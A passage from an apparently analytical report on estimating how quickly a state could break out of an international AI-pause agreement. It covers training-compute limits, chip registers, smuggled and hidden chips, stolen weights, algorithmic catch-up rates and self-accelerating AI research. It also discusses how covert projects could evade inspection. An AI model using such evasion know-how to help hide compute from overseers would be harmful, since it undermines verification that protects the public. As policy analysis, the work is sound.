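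Work inside the companies would be a more realistic test than benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do on messy research tasks. If he is right, a threshold based on benchmarks would make breakout time look too short. But only the companies hold these data, and a state under an agreement would want low scores, which it could get by testing its models with less effort.

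### A limit that inspectors can count

Training compute is easier to measure than a model's ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

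At 10^15 FLOP per second each, 16 chips running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Ten thousand chips would reach the upper limit in 28 hours, so most of the delay comes from the restrictions on chips. An inspector can also check compliance with these restrictions, much as the IAEA could weigh uranium.

Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement but would not make the model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they set the limit low. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP also become more capable as training methods improve. A compute limit can therefore set where a breakout begins and how fast it goes, but the analyst still needs an end point based on what a model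 can do.

### Where the count starts

The natural starting point is the best model that the agreement permits. A suspicious rival would consider three others.

Companies hold unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw data on such models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that including them raised the estimated speedup in Anthropic's progress from 1.7 times to 1.9 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If an invited American evaluator cannot publish what it saw, Beijing will probably assume that the unreleased models are strong.

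Open-weight models are ones whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download them, including a covert project, and nobody can recall them, so they set a minimum starting point for every country.

A state could also start from a stolen model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

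The invented case from the start of this report can show how much this matters. Country A was at 60 on a scale where the threshold is 100, and Country B was at 50. Suppose the speeds are the same as before, but A also has an unreleased model at 70 and someone has published an open-weight model at 55.

| Who breaks out, and from what | Level | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|---|
| A, from its permitted model | 60 | 16 |
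| A, from its unreleased model | 70 | 12 |
| B, from its own model | 50 | 48 |
| B, from the open-weight model | 55 | 44 |
| B, from A's permitted model, stolen | 60 | 40 |
| B, from A's unreleased model, stolen | 70 | 30 |

Stealing the unreleased model takes 18 months off B's breakout time, and a stolen recipe would also raise B's speed. A could prevent much of this by guarding its own models better, without any concession from B. A could also delete the unreleased model, although B would have to believe it had.

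### Working back from the time wanted

The forum proposal from September 2026 starts with a target breakout time and works back to the models that target would permit. Its author considers several other ways to define a pause, such as freezing every company where it stands, banning only dangerous abilities, or capping chips and training runs, but objects that a permitted model could be harmless in itself and still leave a cheater too close to the threshold to be caught in time.

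His threshold is AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help people carry out biological attacks. He wants every program to stay at least two to three years away from it. He expects the estimate to be wrong and wants the true figure to be at least one year, since governments are slow and many institutions hold their top-level meetings only once a year. If the target were one year, he thinks the true figure could be as little as four months.

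In both of his examples the estimate is three times too long. An error of that size is plausible, so a margin of three does not look excessive. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, or within about 28 months. By 10 November he and his colleagues thought one would probably arrive in 2027, at most 14 months away. The forecast had halved in three months, mostly because of one report from METR.

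The proposal also estimates that current models are only one to two years from full self-improvement. Its target is two to three years, so some existing models are already above the permitted level, and it calls for deleting the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

By his own numbers, this would probably not be enough. Deletion cannot push anyone back past the best open-weight models, which he puts six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that to one to two years gives 18 to 32 months at the normal pace, so the low end falls below his minimum. Deletion is also hard to prove, because a copy of the weights fits on a few drives. A rival that suspected a hidden copy would still measure breakout time from the deleted model.

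Limits on chips would have to provide the rest. The author suggests that a pause that permits GPT-6 with a given number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. In a discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a joint pause, one commenter expected chip limits to have a much larger effect. He guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if research on methods continued, but he gave no calculation.

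If the allowed models or chips later proved too generous, the author would have the agreement's overseers lower the limits.

### Does progress speed up near the threshold?

The proposal assumes that the stretch from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the stretch from 60 to 80, because AI will speed up the research. It contrasts this with uranium enrichment, where each pound takes the same work. The contrast is weaker than the proposal suggests, because Iran's last stretch of enrichment was also short, although physicists could calculate how short.

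AI already seems to be speeding up research. METR estimates that Anthropic's recent progress has been about twice as fast as before. But if the remaining problems get harder as fast as research speeds up, the last stretch will not be any shorter. The median figures in Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast, which assume no increase in training compute, show how this could happen.

| Stretch | Humans alone | With AI help | Implied speed-up |
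|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 4 months | 12 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human | 19 years | 4 months | 57 times |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 5 months | 228 times |

Research gets 19 times faster from the first row to the last, yet the stretches between milestones do not get shorter. The forecasters said these figures rest largely on their intuition, and the milestones are not evenly spaced. Gan's scenario fits the proposal better, because the second half of a similar distance goes much faster than the first, but he assumed his speeds too. Recent measurements do not settle the question. The change in METR's doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 is a small acceleration at most, and Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts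 implied.

A lower starting point gives a longer breakout time either way, so the proposal's method still works if its premise is wrong. But the premise affects how far back a program has to go. At a constant 2.5 points a month, Country A would have to return to level 40 to be 24 months from the threshold. If A instead gains 1 point a month between levels 40 and 60, 2 between 60 and 80, and 4 after that, its breakout time from level 60 is 15 months, close to the 16 months at the constant rate. But it only has to return to level 51 to be 24 months from the threshold.

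If the agreement also sealed half of A's chips and this halved its speed, A could stay at 60 and have a breakout time of 30 months. With all its chips, it would have to go back to 45 for the same breakout time. If A paused at 80 with all its chips, it would be only 5 months from the threshold, compared with 8 at the constant speed.

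## Estimating how fast a program could gather and use computing power

Of everything that goes into an AI breakout time, computing power is the most like Iran's centrifuges, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. The calculation also resembles the uranium one. The analyst divides the work by the rate at which the machines do it:

Training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of time usefully used)

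The last term accounts for chips spending much of their time waiting for data, other chips or repairs. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assume a useful share of 40 percent, and Scher and colleagues call 50 percent realistic but optimistic. The example below uses 35 percent.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimated in 2025 that the company xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, then one of the strongest models. Suppose a program did a run of that size on 500,000 H100-equivalents:

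1. At full speed the chips would do 500,000 × 10^15, or 5 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
2. At 35 percent use they would do 1.75 × 10^20.
3. The run would take 5 × 10^26 / 1.75 × 10^20, or 2.86 million seconds, which is 33 days.

The run takes about 16.5 million chip-days however many chips share it, so dividing that total by the number of chips gives the time in days. Sixteen chips would need about 2,800 years.

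The table shows the result of that division for three real sites and some round numbers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the capacity of a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI also estimates the size of Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, and its *AI chips* puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of Colossus 2.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
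|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,110,000 | 15 days |
| Worked example | 500,000 | 33 days |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site, January 2026 | 130,000 | 4 months |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 78,000 | 7 months |
| Round number | 10,000 | 4.5 years |
| Round number | 1,000 | 45 years |
| Round number | 16 | 2,800 years |

The other inputs matter less than the number of chips. At 50 percent use, the worked example takes 23 days. Lower precision, meaning fewer bits per operation, can halve the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed, so a program that could train entirely in 8 bits would finish in about 17 days. An agreement therefore has to specify how operations are counted. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the raw total or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a program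 could not get under a limit by using lower precision.

Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is only a reference point, because the run that produces AI able to automate research could be larger. A run ten times that size would take 11 months on the same chips, but a government in a hurry would probably use more chips. Berg and Ho estimated that an American project with a budget comparable to the Apollo program's, as a share of the economy, could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Those chips would perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent use in 8-bit arithmetic, or 400 times Grok 4's total.

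### Why the last training run is the short part

The final training run would therefore take only weeks for a state with a large stock of chips. In the invented case from the start of this report, Country A needs 16 months to break out. If A did its final run on 500,000 chips, doubling them would shorten the run by about 17 days.

The rest of the time goes on research. Before a large run, researchers have to find a method that works, test it at small scale and fix what fails. Berg and Ho mention "derisking runs", trial runs meant to catch problems before they become expensive, and think such steps may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. More chips let a team try more ideas at once, but many of these steps have to happen in order because the design of one test depends on the result of another.

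Chips also affect the research before the final run, which is the longer part of a breakout, because experiments use them too. An agreement that sealed half of a state's chips would add a month to the run in the example and an unknown but probably larger delay to the research. An estimate based only on the final run would therefore understate the effect of chip limits.

With only a few thousand chips, the final training run is the bottleneck. A covert project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need four and a half years for a run the size of Grok 4's, even if it already knew exactly what to do. It could finish sooner only with a method that needed much less compute.

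### Where the chips would come from

A state breaking out of an agreement could take declared chips away from customers, use chips it had never declared, or build new data centres.

Declared chips would be the largest and quickest source, because they are already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the leading AI companies, so a government could gather many more chips than its leading AI company has. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the United States four to five times the compute of the largest existing project, and that this alone would bring American training runs forward by about a year.

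Companies already reassign large blocks of chips by contract. Epoch AI reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site with about 276,000 H100-equivalents. A government could presumably reassign chips by decree, but it would not get full use of them because they are spread across many sites and a single run works best on chips with fast links between them. Customers would also lose their service, which would be hard to hide.

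An outsider would struggle to say how many chips a company could switch from customers to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's capacity in late 2025 at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips between the two uses.

The best public evidence on undeclared chips concerns China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Together, those chips could do the Grok 4 run in 25 days, or in 10 to 57 days across the range. But Beijing may know about the smuggled chips, most of which are presumably in ordinary commercial use, and could declare them under an agreement. If China left a tenth of the middle estimate undeclared, those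 chips would take about eight months to do the run.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. Several small sites could in principle share a training run, so the total number of hidden chips matters more than the size of any one site. Partly for this reason, their draft would restrict research into training across distant sites.

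Building new data centres would take longest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures of about 4 months for the fastest large AI data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site.

The four-month site is Colossus 1. Work began on 24 April 2024, and 100,000 H100-equivalents were running by 2 September. The company converted a former Electrolux building, so a state starting on empty land might need longer. Even at that pace, building the site and then doing a Grok 4-sized training run on it would take nine and a half months.

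The 12-month figure was a plan for Colossus 2, and the plan seems to have slipped. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. By mid-June, Epoch AI put the servers at about 830 megawatts, or roughly a gigawatt with cooling and other overheads. Its record of the site begins in late February 2025, so reaching a gigawatt probably took 13 to 16 months. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI works from permits and satellite images that can be weeks apart. Across the sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), some of them still unfinished, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

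A new data centre also needs new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the amounts are now large. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs, a type of AI chip, equivalent to about 2 million H100s, which is about as much computing power as China's entire stock of AI chips had at the end of 2025. If an agreement let deliveries continue, the breakout time would shrink even while everyone complied.

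China could not build at that speed from its own factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A Chinese breakout that relied on new data centres would therefore need imports, which other governments could try to cut off. The United States has more chips to begin with and better access to new ones, so building data centres would shorten its breakout time more than China's.

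### What limits on training and chips would do to the time

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted the most detailed set of limits. Their draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, bans those above 10^24, and sets a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP. Many are open-weight, so an agreement could only try to stop people from making large improvements to them.

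The table gives the time that two stocks of chips would need to reach each limit, at 35 percent use.

| Run | 16 H100-equivalents | 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | 3 weeks | 1 minute |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of older models) | 7 months | 10 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on new training) | 5.7 years | 95 minutes |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,800 years | 33 days |

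The FLOP limits would hardly slow a state that had decided to ignore them, since half a million chips would pass the highest limit in an hour and a half. They mainly affect the starting point, by keeping the permitted models weak.

The rule on clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents does more to hinder a covert project. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared sites and submit a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. A project using only 16 H100-equivalents could still pass the limit on improving an older model in seven months, or in ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' more favourable assumptions. The rule is therefore much weaker against a project that starts from a strong open-weight model.

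The register would be incomplete for the first four months, and each side would have to rely on its own intelligence about the other. Scher and colleagues considered a staged version, in which the largest sites would have to be declared within 10 days and those above 10,000 H100-equivalents within another 30. Staging would match the order in which inspectors could find the sites, but it would leave more time to hide the smaller ones.

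The authors' main objection to their own draft is that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

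The same dispute arose over Iran's 13,000 stored centrifuges, which Nephew could argue would take months to reinstall. That argument does not apply to chips in a declared data centre, which already have power, cooling and connections, so an agreement that only switched them off would probably add weeks to breakout time. Removing the cables between chips, or moving the chips into storage, might add more, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much.

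Notice periods would help only against a state that left openly. MIRI's *Summary* would require a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke recommends 4 months. He is concerned that a country outside the agreement could get enough chips and build superintelligence in as little as 4 months, and the shorter notice would let members resume their own work in time to stay ahead of it.

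### How well anyone knows the national totals

Nobody has counted the world's AI chips the way inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges. Epoch AI instead adds up sales from company accounts and uses customs records to work out where the chips went. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

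Outsiders know the American sites better, but still not well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth and that it easily misses sites below 100 megawatts. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site could hold almost 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. Intelligence agencies probably know of many sites that a public tracker misses, but they do not publish their counts.

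Even China's total computing power is in dispute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems, and it omits China from its chart of planned expansion.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure for China's AI computing power of 788 EFLOPS (788 × 10^18 FLOP per second) in June 2025, presented at a Chinese industry conference. It also cites a forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 from the market research firm IDC. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the forecast comes to about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for the same date imply about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, plus the 660,000 smuggled chips, for a total near 1.9 million. Smuggled chips missing from the Chinese figures could explain most of the gap, though the two counts may also be based on different definitions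 of an AI chip.

The smuggling estimate is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI allows for a share between 10 and 80 percent. Trade records do not resolve the uncertainty, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's chip total from how much computing Chinese users demand. Its analyst assumes that 20 percent of the chips are in use at any moment, with a range of 10 to 30 percent. Each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so a five-point error would shift it by roughly a million.

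The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new compute by rated speed, but that real performance may be lower. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. By an index that includes them, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing speed grew 2.6 times. If automated researchers did much of the work in a breakout, a count in H100-equivalents would understate how fast the danger was growing.

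These errors matter much more for hidden breakout than for open breakout. If China pooled all its chips in the open, a Grok 4-sized run would take 16 days by the lower total and 9 by the higher one, and a week's difference would not change any government's plans. But the difference between the totals is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, which could do the same run in three weeks if they were all hidden and well connected. Hidden American chips pose the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025. If the United States had 72 percent of them, it had about 11 million, and one percent of that could do the run in five months. Beijing would need a register of American chips accurate to better than one percent to rule that out.

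## Estimating the effect of better algorithms and automated research

What a program can do with its chips depends on its algorithms, so even a perfect register of chips would not be enough to estimate breakout time. A covert project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four and a half years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If a better method reached the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the project would finish in under six months. An analyst therefore also has to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves and how much AI speeds up the research that improves it.

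### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers usually estimate the effect of better algorithms by tracking how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient marker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

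In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the general rate at about threefold a year, which became the standard figure. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers have since gained a lot from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason through problems, so the figure is probably too low now.

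Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to capture all the gains at once. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores for 179 models into a single capability scale, which Epoch AI now publishes in rescaled form as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Then they fitted an equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much a model's capability rises with extra training compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. For the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average value of k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

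The weak point is k, because estimating it required models of different sizes that shared one training recipe. The authors had only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each.

| Model family | k | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |

When k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so the equation attributes more of the progress to better methods. The estimates for the three model families range from no gain to a 50-fold gain per year. The authors distrust the LLaMA 3.1 value but found no strong reason to drop it.

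In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho thinks the gain is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. He also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, a rival could get much of it by copying a dataset.

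### The rate for a follower

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher for developers catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. In December 2025 a researcher at MIRI put the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

The researcher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. For each level on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), the researcher identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median reduction across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. At those rates, the compute needed for a given level halves every two to three months.

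Rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The researcher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong about them. His other objections still seem sound. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

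The researcher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. The researcher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold over the year to September 2026, and Shah expected about 13-fold. Both forecasts were far above the standard threefold figure.

The table shows what these rates would mean for the covert project with 10,000 H100-equivalents if it waited a year for better methods and then trained a model as capable as Grok 4.

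| Efficiency gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Length of the run after a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training only, 2012 to 2023 | 18 months |
| 6-fold | Leading models, whole of training | 9 months |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 3.4 months |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 4 weeks |

Even at the slowest rate, the project would finish in 30 months if it waited and 54 if it started at once. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so there has already been more than a year of this progress, and a follower could probably match Grok 4 today with a small fraction of the original compute.

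The catch-up rate suits a follower because a follower can use everything others have already worked out, including their models. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, since the compute behind the stronger model would distort the result. The MIRI researcher included them because future developers will normally use whatever models exist, and this seems the right choice for a covert project.

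The catch-up rate is the wrong one to use for a leader, because nobody has reached the threshold and so the leader has no existing result to reproduce more efficiently. The sixfold rate for leading models is a better guide to its progress, although that rate also comes from years when every leader was adding chips.

### How methods spread

Followers learn from published research, and sometimes from seeing that a new level is possible. They also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can hinder distillation by restricting access to its models. One commenter on the MIRI estimate pointed out that someone must also have paid for the stronger model first. If much of the catch-up rate comes from distillation, the rate should fall during a pause, because followers would have no new strong models to copy. Gan's scenario assumes a similar decline.

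A follower can use an open-weight model instead of training its own. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the ECI. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI found a longer lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, by the developers of the WeirdML benchmark, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four months gives eight, the upper end of the six to eight months that the forum proposal of September 2026 assumed.

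The gap may also be growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models by how often people prefer their answers in blind votes. The best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 percent in August 2024 and by 3.3 percent in March 2026.

Stolen weights would remove the lag altogether. A stolen training recipe would give a follower the leader's efficiency, but the follower would still need the chips to use it. An analyst should treat theft as a separate case rather than raise the annual rate to account for it, because the gain would come all at once.

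### Whether a leader can improve without more chips

An agreement that capped chips might also slow algorithmic progress, because many recent methods seem to help only when a developer has a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pre-training efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms increase capability until A equals T, after which further improvements have no effect until the developer gets more compute.

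They also give a reason to doubt that a cap would work so well. Developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Under a cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs. The historical record can't show how much this would matter, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Experiments need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest had taken a lot of compute to develop and validate.

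### When AI research speeds itself up

If AI systems do the research, better methods produce better AI, which then finds better methods. Researchers describe the strength of this feedback with a number called r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress speeds up by itself only when r is greater than 1.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. If r is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the extra research isn't enough, and each doubling takes longer. If doubling research effort immediately doubles the pace of progress, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

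| r | Months for doublings 1 to 5 | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | 39.5 months |
| 1.0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2.0, 1.6 | 13.3 months |

The slowest and fastest cases are about two months apart after two doublings and more than two years apart after five. So r matters little for a program close to the threshold and a great deal for one far from it, where an agreement would be meant to keep every program.

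Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known version of this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They warned that if the feedback is strong enough, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the feedback with compute held fixed, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, they acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates of returns to research, so the two are not independent evidence.

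The main objection is that research depends on experiments as well as thinking. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill assume that experimental compute counts for about two-thirds of research, so automating the thinking improves only the remaining third. According to a summary posted with the article, this cuts the effective returns about threefold and puts them below 1. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the two-thirds figure by giving research teams randomly assigned compute budgets.

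Cunningham and colleagues offer the most recent calculation. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which corresponds to r. They set it at 1, because both efficiency and research input had been growing about threefold a year.
- The increase in research effort for each extra ECI point. One point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models.
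- The number of ECI points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds, which they estimate at 6.5.

Break-even is therefore 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 15 percent more research effort per point. They estimated the actual gain from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed negligible research uplift at the start and used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported by 2026. Since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, the gain was about 9 percent per point, below break-even.

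That result depends on algorithms improving threefold a year. In the same formula, a sixfold rate raises the return to research to ln(6) / ln(3), or 1.63, and lowers break-even to about 9 percent. A tenfold rate lowers it to about 7 percent, which would mean the feedback already sustains itself.

But the 9 percent is probably much too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and they note that staff are only one input to research. If staff count for a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's mix, a fourfold uplift multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is about 3 percent per point, which is below break-even at all three rates.

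So the feedback probably does not sustain itself yet. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point is also probably rising, since each new generation of models has helped researchers more than the last.

An acceleration could also start and then stall, because AI may improve only the parts of training where results are easy to check. If those parts use half of the compute, cutting their compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency.

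A program can also speed up without any self-sustaining feedback by adding chips and staff. In normal times, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. An agreement that froze chip purchases would remove that source of acceleration, but not the gains from better methods.

### What the 2026 measurements show

Most evidence on research uplift comes from the companies that build the models. The table orders the main measurements roughly from activity to results.

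| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 |
| Share of AI research work that Claude leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own uplift | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
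| Speed of Anthropic's overall progress | METR, working inside Anthropic | 1.7 to 1.9 times |

The speed-ups shrink as the measure gets closer to overall progress, partly because people still do some of the steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The 1.6-fold figure from the calculation above, which counts staff as a third of research input, is close to METR's measurement. Anthropic has separately reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is only just consistent with METR's estimate.

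The 26 percent figure is hard to interpret as a measure of speed, because a model can lead a task that people would have finished just as quickly, and because Anthropic's models were judging the kind of work they do themselves. The figure does show that the company's way of working changed a great deal in six months.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI wrote the definition and ran the tests. Naam reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing much slower progress than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much its researchers now use the models, but not how much faster the research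 goes.

Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to research, which is harder to automate than writing code. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025.

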